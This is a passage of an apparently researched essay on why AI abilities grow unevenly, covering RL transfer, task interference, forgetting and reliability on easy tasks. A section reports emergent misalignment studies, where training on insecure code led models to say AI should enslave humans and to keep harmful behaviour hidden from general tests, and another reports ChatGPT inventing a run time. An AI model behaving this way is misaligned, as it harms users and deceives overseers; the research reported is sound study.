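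*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of broad transfer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied both the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came from a verifier in some runs and from a reward model in others. A reward model is a separate network that predicts how much people would like an answer, without access to the correct one.

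| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points, although the training set contained almost no programming. Training on chat requests improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Formatting explains little of the gain in mathematics, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of answers, while formatting errors fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. That check did not cover code, where formatting could matter more.

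Training on mathematics also improved conversation scores, but they levelled off far below those achieved with the reward model. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3. A language model judged the conversations, and it may favour some of the same qualities as the reward model. But the gap remained on a second conversation test after adjusting for length and layout.

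*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Practice in finding counterexamples, with a program checking them, raised the score on one set of mathematics problems from 13% to 65%, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 83% to 88%. The untrained model already presented its GSM8K answers correctly, so the five-point gain is a more believable estimate of the improvement in reasoning. It is still real transfer, since imitation alone brought no gain on that test.

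These experiments used small models, mostly from the Qwen family, while leading developers train on far more data from many more fields. In the small models, gains spread widely among mathematics, code and related reasoning. They spread partly to conversation, inconsistently to science, and hardly at all to unfamiliar puzzles.

### New abilities or easier access to old ones

Training on chat requests may improve a model's mathematics because the model already had the ability and only needed to use it more often. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gains in mathematics and code appeared after training on only 1,000 prompts, which fits this explanation. If so, reinforcement learning would bring out what pretraining had taught, and an ability that pretraining never provided would stay weak.

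Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of its attempts and problem B on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50% because it can no longer solve B.

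The researchers found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but the untrained versions overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems that it had solved at least once, and found a valid solution to 24 of them. They also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already within the range of what the untrained models would write. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because they compared the probabilities of 16 answers from each model on only two problems.

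By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every number of attempts. Imitation can therefore add abilities that a model's own trial and error did not. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, however, imitation was the method that damaged performance on other tasks.

Several later papers dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others became unsolvable, so the total could fall even though the model had learned to solve new problems. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on difficult tests. Yin and colleagues also found that their trained models did better than untrained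 ones at every number of attempts up to 32, although Yue and colleagues often saw untrained models overtake trained ones only after more than 32 attempts.

Neither side can show with this measure that an ability was completely absent. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If the model solves the problem after training, the training may have turned a very rare success into a common one.

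*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving familiar steps can give a model new abilities. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem on 0.6% of attempts. If practice raises each step to 95%, it succeeds on 60% of attempts. The model has learned no new steps, but it now usually solves a problem it almost never solved before. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that researchers have seen models combine known skills this way, but that it is unclear how far models can learn completely new ones.

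Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers the model gives but not how it internally represents its arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since a model may build a few new features without changing how it represents those errors.

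The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise view, that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the model already is to solving the task. It makes success more frequent on tasks the model sometimes solves, and it may produce new behaviour at the edge of the model's competence. On this view, training spreads gains to latent abilities and to tasks built from familiar steps. An ability far below the human level is less likely to benefit unless pretraining has already supplied its parts.

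### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can trace its weaknesses back to its training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a model small enough to make this possible. It plays the 15 puzzle, in which the player puts numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

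Bhatia generated a million random boards and solved each with a conventional algorithm. He wrote every board and its solution as a sequence of symbols and trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol. When the model is given a new board, the symbols it predicts are moves in the puzzle.

The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It could not have memorised them, since the puzzle has over ten trillion possible arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so these errors could not be spotted by looking for low confidence.

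Accuracy was nearly perfect on typical boards but fell sharply on easier ones, which are extremely rare among random boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million would probably contain none. Accuracy depended on how often similar boards appeared in training, not on how hard a board is for a person.

Every solution passes through a position one move from the end, so the model had seen a million of these positions, but only after a long sequence of moves. It could make the right last move after such a sequence but could not apply the same knowledge when a puzzle started one move from the solution. A person who had learned the goal of the puzzle could do both.

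The experiment shows that an uneven profile can arise from ordinary training on a biased sample, without any conflict between abilities or limit on size. It does not show that large language models fail for the same reason, since they train on far more varied data and developers can add examples when they find a weakness. The same mechanism could still explain some of their failures on everyday matters that the training text rarely mentions.

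### A theory of uneven updates

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, May 2026) proposes a general theory of how training produces such uneven profiles. Each training step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The theory measures how much that change also improves each ability.

Let g be the gradient of the loss, which determines the change in the parameters, and let ∇Cᵢ be the direction in which ability i improves fastest. The share of the update that goes to ability i is

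Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

The shares add up to 1. Multiplying an ability's share by the size of each update and adding up over training gives its total allocation Wᵢ. The gain Gᵢ is the difference between the ability's level at the end of training and at the start. Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance of these gains, and their main result is a lower bound on it:

Var(G) ≥ α² · Var(W) − K

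The bound means that if some abilities receive much more of the update than others, the gains must also be uneven. K is an error term that is small when the training steps are small. The result assumes that abilities change smoothly with the parameters, that no update harms any ability, and that each unit of update produces a gain between two constants, α and β.

These assumptions are not quite enough to prove the bound. Suppose training first puts one unit into mathematics, with a gain of 2 per unit, and then two units into planning, with a gain of 1 per unit. Both abilities gain 2, so the variance of the gains is 0, but with an α of 1 and a negligible K, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.25. The bound holds if the gain per unit is constant, or if the ranking of the abilities by their share of the update stays the same throughout training.

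Even where it holds, the bound adds little to the definitions, because an ability's share already measures how much a small update would change it. If small updates keep favouring the same abilities, their uneven gains add up to large uneven gains. The variance of gains is also a poor measure of a savant profile. If mathematics starts 2 standard deviations above the human average and planning starts 2 below, and planning gains 4 while mathematics gains nothing, the profile becomes even, although the training was very jagged by Shu and Wei's definition.

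The most useful part of the theory for the third premise is the idea of coupling. Two abilities are positively coupled if the parameter changes that improve one also improve the other, so training on either helps both. With strong coupling, narrow rewards can have broad effects. Yin and colleagues' results suggest strong coupling between mathematics and code, at least in one small model, while Yang and colleagues' results suggest weak coupling between mathematics and logic puzzles.

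Shu and Wei report no experiments, but the theory makes testable predictions. An uneven distribution of updates early in training should predict uneven gains later, and should predict them better than model size does. A larger model trained on the same narrow objective should be better overall but still uneven. Adding objectives for neglected abilities should improve those abilities. Testing these predictions requires a list of abilities, and Shu and Wei acknowledge that no list is uniquely correct.

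### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in autumn 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, where she argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this is not true of AI.

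One of her examples is a school math problem about a man who picks kiwis over three days, which includes the irrelevant remark that five of them were smaller than average. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that remarks like this made every model they tested substantially worse at such problems.

Mitchell traces the difference to how people and models learn. Language models learn by passively predicting text, whereas people are curious, seek out information and act on the world to see what happens. People also have bodies and care about the consequences of their actions. She thinks the strange errors of language models show that any internal picture of the world they have is unlike ours.

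Her description fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own solutions and learns from the results. But a model that answers isolated problems still barely acts on an environment. Yue and colleagues suggest that their trained models may have discovered nothing new partly because they lacked repeated interaction with an environment, which supports part of her explanation.

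Bhatia's experiment offers a simpler explanation for some of the errors than one based on bodies or emotions. His model fails on easy boards because they were missing from its training data. But the experiment also supports Sutskever's view. A person could learn the puzzle from one explanation and would immediately recognise a solved board, while the model failed to recognise one after a million examples.

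Mitchell's claim that skills do not predict one another is too strong. Across models, scores on different text benchmarks correlate closely, and within a single model, training on mathematics can improve coding. Elementary mistakes have also become rare in the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks chosen because a failure would be surprising, and the top five solved 96% to 98% of them on a single attempt. But these results do not refute Sutskever, because a high score can come from broad training data as well as from good generalisation.

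Developers may not need models that generalise as well as people do if they can train them on enough different tasks. After training on only 5,000 logic problems, Yang and colleagues' model improved from 21% to 98% on that kind of problem. A company could remove many weaknesses in the same way, one domain at a time. But this would add skills without improving the model's ability to acquire them, and the model would remain weak at tasks nobody had thought to include.

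## Can one network hold every ability at once?

Removing weaknesses one domain at a time works only if training on each new domain leaves ability in the others intact. The fourth premise of the argument for even growth is therefore that one network can hold all the gains with little interference between tasks.

### How tasks interfere

A language model uses largely the same parameters for every task, so an adjustment that improves its law may damage its chemistry. Gradients determine whether this happens. The gradient of a task's loss describes how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of tasks A and B, and η sets the size of the step, then a step on task A alone changes the loss on task B by about

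ΔL_B ≈ −η · (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, practice on A also improves B, which Shu and Wei call positive coupling. If it is negative, practice on A makes B worse.

Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and always outputs its value. Task A requires an output of 1, task B requires −1, and the loss on each is the squared error. At θ = 0 both losses are 1 and the gradients are −2 and 2, so their product is −4. A step on task A with learning rate η = 0.1 moves θ to 0.2, which lowers the loss on A to 0.64 and raises the loss on B to 1.44. Training on both tasks at once doesn't help, because the gradients cancel and θ stays at 0, where both losses are still 1.

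Adding a second parameter w lets the network output θ + w on task A and θ − w on task B. At θ = w = 0, the gradients are (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and their dot product is −4 + 4 = 0. The same step on task A now lowers its loss to 0.36 and leaves the loss on B at 1. Training on both tasks leads to θ = 0 and w = 1, where both losses are 0. The extra parameter removed the conflict, but only because the network could distinguish the two tasks. Researchers expect interference to shrink as networks grow because added parameters can remove conflicts in this way.

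### Languages in one model

Languages are a convenient test of capacity, because researchers can add more and measure the effect on the rest. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) kept a model's size fixed and increased the number of languages in its training text from 7 to 100. The researchers tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond that, performance fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100, a decline the researchers named the "curse of multilinguality".

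Widening the network mostly removed the problem. When the researchers increased the layers from 768 units to 960, a model with 30 languages matched the one with 7. A model with 100 languages still lagged at 1,152 units, which they attributed to a fixed-size vocabulary having to cover many more languages.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost more precisely with 774 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula for the loss on each language:

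L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. The positive exponent means more languages require a larger model. The negative exponent means each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model also learns from the others. To cover four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language.

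Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model takes about 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.8 times as much compute to train. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would together take four times as much compute and have four times as many parameters. Sharing a network therefore saves about 65% of the parameters but little training compute.

Some languages share a network better than others. Longpre and colleagues also scored how much training on one language helps another, on a scale where 0 means no effect. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so on average the languages interfered with each other. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. How much one language helped another did not predict how much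 it was helped in return.

In principle, adding languages could take much less capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a model's capacity needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages for it to represent them well. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The paper still found a curse of multilinguality in real models, so training evidently doesn't find the arrangement that needs the least capacity. The size of the curse depended on the data, the compute and the method of evaluation.

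### Text, images and sound

Different kinds of data, or modalities, have less in common than languages do. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, compared models trained on two modalities with pairs of separate models of the same size. They described the loss of a combined model as

L_combined = average loss of the separate models − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

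C measures how much the modalities help each other. The last two terms measure how much they interfere with each other by competing, and these terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Separate models do better until the scale is large enough for C to exceed the sum of those two terms, after which the combined model does better.

For speech and text, the formula predicted a break-even point at 28.35 billion parameters and about 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a model with 30 billion parameters, and it outperformed the separate models. They tested the prediction only for this pair, so the break-even points for other pairs are extrapolations. They also found that progress on one modality could stall while the average loss kept falling. In one run of a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps. Such stalls were rarer in larger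 models.

More recent work has found combinations that hardly compete even in small models. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 520 billion tokens of text and a similar amount of video. It predicted new web text slightly better than a model trained on the text alone. Adding images with captions made text prediction worse, which the researchers attribute to the unusual style of captions rather than to the images. On text less similar to the training data, every combination did somewhat worse relative to the text-only model.

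The results in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) are less favourable. In 268 training runs with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, text and images interfered with each other, and images interfered even more with audio. Audio hardly affected the other two. The researchers describe part of the interference as a loss of effective size:

N_eff = N · e^(c(1 − h))

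Here h is a modality's share of the training data, and a negative c means that the other modalities take up capacity. If c were −0.5 and half the data were text, the model would handle text as if it had only 78% of its parameters. The resulting increase in loss shrinks as the model grows.

The two teams may disagree because they used different data and designs. Khandelwal and colleagues trained on images with captions, which also caused problems for Tong and colleagues. A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, which improved performance on both. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) likewise recommends sharing the attention layers and separating the feed-forward ones. The choice may matter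 less in large models, since *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that Shukor and colleagues trained 457 image-text models with various designs and found little difference between them at scale.

A mixture of experts lets the network learn such a division. It replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Khandelwal and colleagues' models had 16 experts, of which the router chose two per token, and one more that processed every token. The largest model used 2.6 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters per token. A token produces no gradient for the experts it isn't sent to, so learning from it can't directly damage what they have learned. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, experts specialised in text or images without being instructed to. But the design doesn't eliminate interference, since all the interference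 that Khandelwal and colleagues measured occurred in models of this type. Text and images still share the attention layers and compete for experts.

### Forgetting

Developers train models in stages, and the data in a later stage may include little of what the model learned earlier. The model can then lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy is to keep training on the old material. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a text-only model on another 50 billion tokens. When 10 billion of these were text and the rest were images and audio, the loss on text jumped and did not settle. When 40 billion were text, there was no such spike. Avoiding separate stages can also help. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that a model trained on images from the start did better on language tests than one whose training first included them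 60% of the way through.

A general model has too many abilities for a developer to rehearse them all, so the method of training also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some by imitating worked answers and others by reinforcement learning. Scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with imitation, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. The researchers compared the best results from dozens of training settings, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the difference.

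Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original answers. They measured this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and p(y) is its probability afterwards. An invented example shows how two equally accurate models can differ:

| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
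|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Correct, in the model's usual wording | 50% | 82.5% | 1% |
| Correct, in a wording it rarely uses | 10% | 16.5% | 98% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, while imitation moves the model towards whatever wording the examples use. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition network. For the small network, the researchers could work out which correct labels were closest to its existing answers. Imitating those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so imitation isn't harmful in itself. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities mainly because the model learns from its own outputs.

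Updates therefore cause less forgetting when they change the model's answers less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size of the parameter changes nor the share of parameters that changed predicted forgetting consistently.

Staying close to the original model probably makes it harder to gain new abilities. Training a model on its own answers may preserve old abilities for the same reason that it added few new ones in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues trained each model on only one new task, so their results cannot show whether small losses add up over hundreds of tasks. If they do, forgetting could partly explain why a new version of a commercial model is sometimes worse at something than the old one.

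### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one task can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, up from 0% before the training. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

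Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learned from the intention the answers implied as well as from the code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a further argument by Soligo and colleagues that training produces a broad change in behaviour more easily than a narrow one.

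Narrow training seems to affect a model's behaviour most in situations related to the training data, rather than equally everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured, before the harmful training, how similar a model's internal representation of each test question was to its representation of the training data. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the later answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for example from medical advice to code, roughly halved the effect. Inside the models, the change caused by bad medical advice closely resembled the change caused by risky financial advice, but in one model it had almost nothing in common with the change caused by insecure code.

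Scale doesn't remove this kind of coupling. Abilities compete less for capacity as models grow, but according to Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment is usually more common in larger models. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduces the misalignment. However, *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Dubiński and colleagues found the harmful behaviour intact when questions resembled the original training data, even though general tests no longer detected it.

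The same coupling can spread improvements. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data was meant to encourage beneficial traits. The model scored 0.607 on those traits, compared with 0.406 for a model trained with the same compute on ordinary data alone. It was also less deceptive when using tools, which the added data did not cover.

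These experiments are only indirect evidence about abilities, because they measure dispositions, and a model that gives bad medical advice may still know the right advice. But they show that a developer cannot correct one part of a network's behaviour and assume that the rest will stay the same.

### What counts as one system

A chatbot may look like a single system to its users and still consist of several models and programs. Four designs are common in discussions of this question:

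| Design | How it combines abilities | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | Every task uses the same parameters | Interference |
| Mixture of experts | Tasks share some layers and divide up others | Less interference, but still some |
| Router over separate models | Each question goes to one of several models | The router chooses the wrong model |
| Model with tools | The model calls other programs | The model doesn't call the tool, or misuses it |

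For the fourth premise, a single system is best defined as one set of parameters trained together. A mixture of experts meets this definition because its experts and router are trained together and no expert can answer a question alone. A router that chooses among separately trained models does not meet it.

Keeping the models separate prevents interference but also stops them from learning from each other. Suppose each of two models solves 95% of the problems in its own field and 40% of those in the other's. If the router sends 90% of problems to the right model, the combined system solves 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of them. A problem that requires both fields may be too hard for either model.

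A tool can make up for a model's weakness without changing the model. For example, a model might multiply two eight-digit numbers correctly 10% of the time on its own and 99% of the time with a calculator. If it uses the calculator on 80% of such problems, it gets 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 81% of them right. Without the calculator, its accuracy is still 10%. A search engine makes up for gaps in knowledge in the same way.

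Some of a model's apparent weaknesses come from missing tools. R&D World describes a video in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, then told it to stop a few seconds later. ChatGPT reported a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. A timer would fix the measurement, but the model could still invent a result the next time it lacked a tool.

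Engineers can add a calculator or a timer to a model of any size, so testing whether scaling removes savant-like unevenness requires evaluating the trained model without these tools.

### Specialised services or one general model

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the need for a single general system in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people want particular tasks done, such as translating a text or designing a part, and that specialised AI services can do them. Developing AI is also a set of tasks, so some services could build new services. The collection could then acquire any ability without one component that has them all, and it would not be a defect for a component to be brilliant at one thing and useless at others. Drexler also thought that services with limited jobs and resources would be easier to control than a single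 powerful agent.

Some results in biology offer limited support for specialisation. R&D World cites two from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on a standard test. GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model nearly 200 times larger. These results show that size alone doesn't determine performance, but they don't isolate the effect of specialisation. MSA Pairformer's advantage, for example, may come partly from its input, a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), which is a set of related sequences lined up for comparison.

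Longpre and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training 2-billion-parameter models, each on a single language, starting either from scratch or from a model already trained on many languages. The multilingual starting point was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Specialists may therefore have the advantage where data and compute are plentiful, but few fields have hundreds of billions of tokens of their own, and a field with little data benefits from what a model has learned elsewhere.

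A general model can also handle problems that have no specialist because they cross fields or because nobody anticipated them. Scores on different benchmarks rise together across models, so a better general model usually improves in many fields at once, whereas a developer of specialists has to improve each one separately.

Developers can combine the two approaches by letting a general model call specialised ones as tools. The general model then doesn't need to match the specialists, but it has to identify when it needs one, send it the right query and detect when the answer makes no sense. A model that was very weak in biology would do all of this poorly in that field, however good the biology tool was.

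## Does reliability keep pace with ability?

A general model that calls on specialised tools must recognise every case where it needs one. The fifth premise of the argument for even growth is that models become more consistent at this as their ability grows.

People call a model unreliable for four different reasons, each of which requires its own test:

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
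| Errors on easy tasks | A model that wins mathematics prizes misreads a clock | Tasks that nearly all people can do |
| Different answers to the same question | A model is right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday | The same question, many times |
| Sensitivity to wording | A model's answer changes when the user rephrases | The same question in several forms |
| Abilities lost between versions | An updated model fails at something its predecessor could do | The same test for both versions |

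All four concern a finished model. Instability during training is a separate problem. The loss normally falls gradually, but an unusually large adjustment of the parameters can make it jump, and sometimes it doesn't recover. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. How smoothly training runs does not determine whether the finished model is dependable.

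### Errors on easy tasks

The best-known study of this question is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), whose first author later led the work on the ADeLe scales. The researchers tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, built by an international group of researchers. The tasks included sums, anagrams, and questions about geography and science. For each task, they chose a feature that tracks how hard people find a problem, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then used people's judgements to put all the tasks on a common scale of difficulty.

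Models did better on problems that people find easier, and the larger models improved a lot on hard ones. But the researchers found no range of easy problems in which either the models made no errors or people reliably noticed the errors.

The title's "less reliable" also refers to a change in how models failed. Early models often avoided a question, while later ones usually gave a plausible answer even when it was wrong. A new model can therefore be more accurate than an old one and still give more wrong answers. For example, the old model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoid 40 and get 20 wrong, while the new one answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong.

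These results are for models from 2023 and earlier, which did not reason at length before answering. Kelly and colleagues' results on simple tasks suggest that elementary errors have since become much rarer overall, but current models still make many in some areas, especially vision.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gives an example from July 2026. The researchers showed four chatbots an eye chart and asked which way each symbol pointed:

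| Chatbot | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

More reasoning nearly closed the gap for Grok, made little difference to Claude and made GPT slightly worse. Using more computation to answer a question is one form of scaling, and here it did not reliably remove errors on an easy task.

### Reading a clock

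ClockBench tests whether models can read analogue clocks. It has 180 clock designs and 720 questions, which ask for the time shown, the time after some interval, the time in another city, or the result of turning one of the hands. The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 89.1% (from 2025) |

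The first row comes from The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, the second from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the third from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The AI Index gives the March score as 50.1% in its summary and 50.6% in the chapter. The best model at that time was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The comparison with the launch results is rough. ClockBench's undated leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9%. The best score at launch was 13.3%, although Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier. The scoring or test conditions may have changed. Even so, the gap between people and the best model has shrunk from about 76 percentage points to about 22 in a year.

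Other strong models remained far behind the leader. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%. More reasoning did not help on the undated leaderboard either, where GPT-5 scored 32.8% in its chat version and 11.1% with high reasoning effort.

Models also make larger errors than people when reading clocks. According to Stanford HAI, people who misread a clock were off by a median of three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Confusing the hands can produce errors of this size. At three o'clock, the hour hand points to 3 and the minute hand to 12, so a model that swaps them reads 12:15, which is off by 2 hours and 45 minutes.

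Researchers disagree about whether more training data would solve the problem. In a study by Fu and colleagues that Stanford HAI describes, models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or clocks with distorted dials. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports that, on clean images, more specialised training raised the share of clocks a 4-billion-parameter model read to within one minute from 16.8% to 67.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model in general, read 22.0% of the same clocks that accurately. Reading clocks thus does not require a large model, and Gemini's greater general ability did not automatically make it good at the task.

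Some researchers now use models to read clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), a study of the clocks that image generators draw, used one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model to read every dial separately. A Google model read the dials that remained unsettled, and the study's author decided the last few. The readings only had to be accurate enough to sort the dials into broad classes, such as correct to within five minutes or showing 10:10. Judging by their ClockBench scores, the models of September 2025 would have been poor choices for this.

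### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Driving is correct because the car has to be there. The question about the repair shop is a variant.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models that month through Opper, a company that provides access to AI models. On the first run, 42 recommended walking. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times:

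| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Of the models, 33 consistently got an easy task wrong. Another 15 got it right only some of the time, so a single test would have given a misleading result for many of them. Even ten runs are too few to establish high reliability, since a model that is right 74% of the time has a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

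Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% chose driving. Wunderlich compares them with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, but the human figure reflects differences between people, while GPT-5's reflects variation in one model's answers. People who clicked quickly through the survey may also have done worse than they would when deciding whether to take their own car.

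*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the wrong answers to salience bias, in which an explicit detail, the short distance, outweighs an unstated requirement. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this effect in seven open models. They calculated a score from the probabilities the model gives to the two answers:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A score above 0 favours walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the distance is short. A model that accounts for the need to bring the car should score below 0 for the car wash at every distance.

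Instead, the score fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. The purpose of the trip only shifted it by a roughly constant amount δ:

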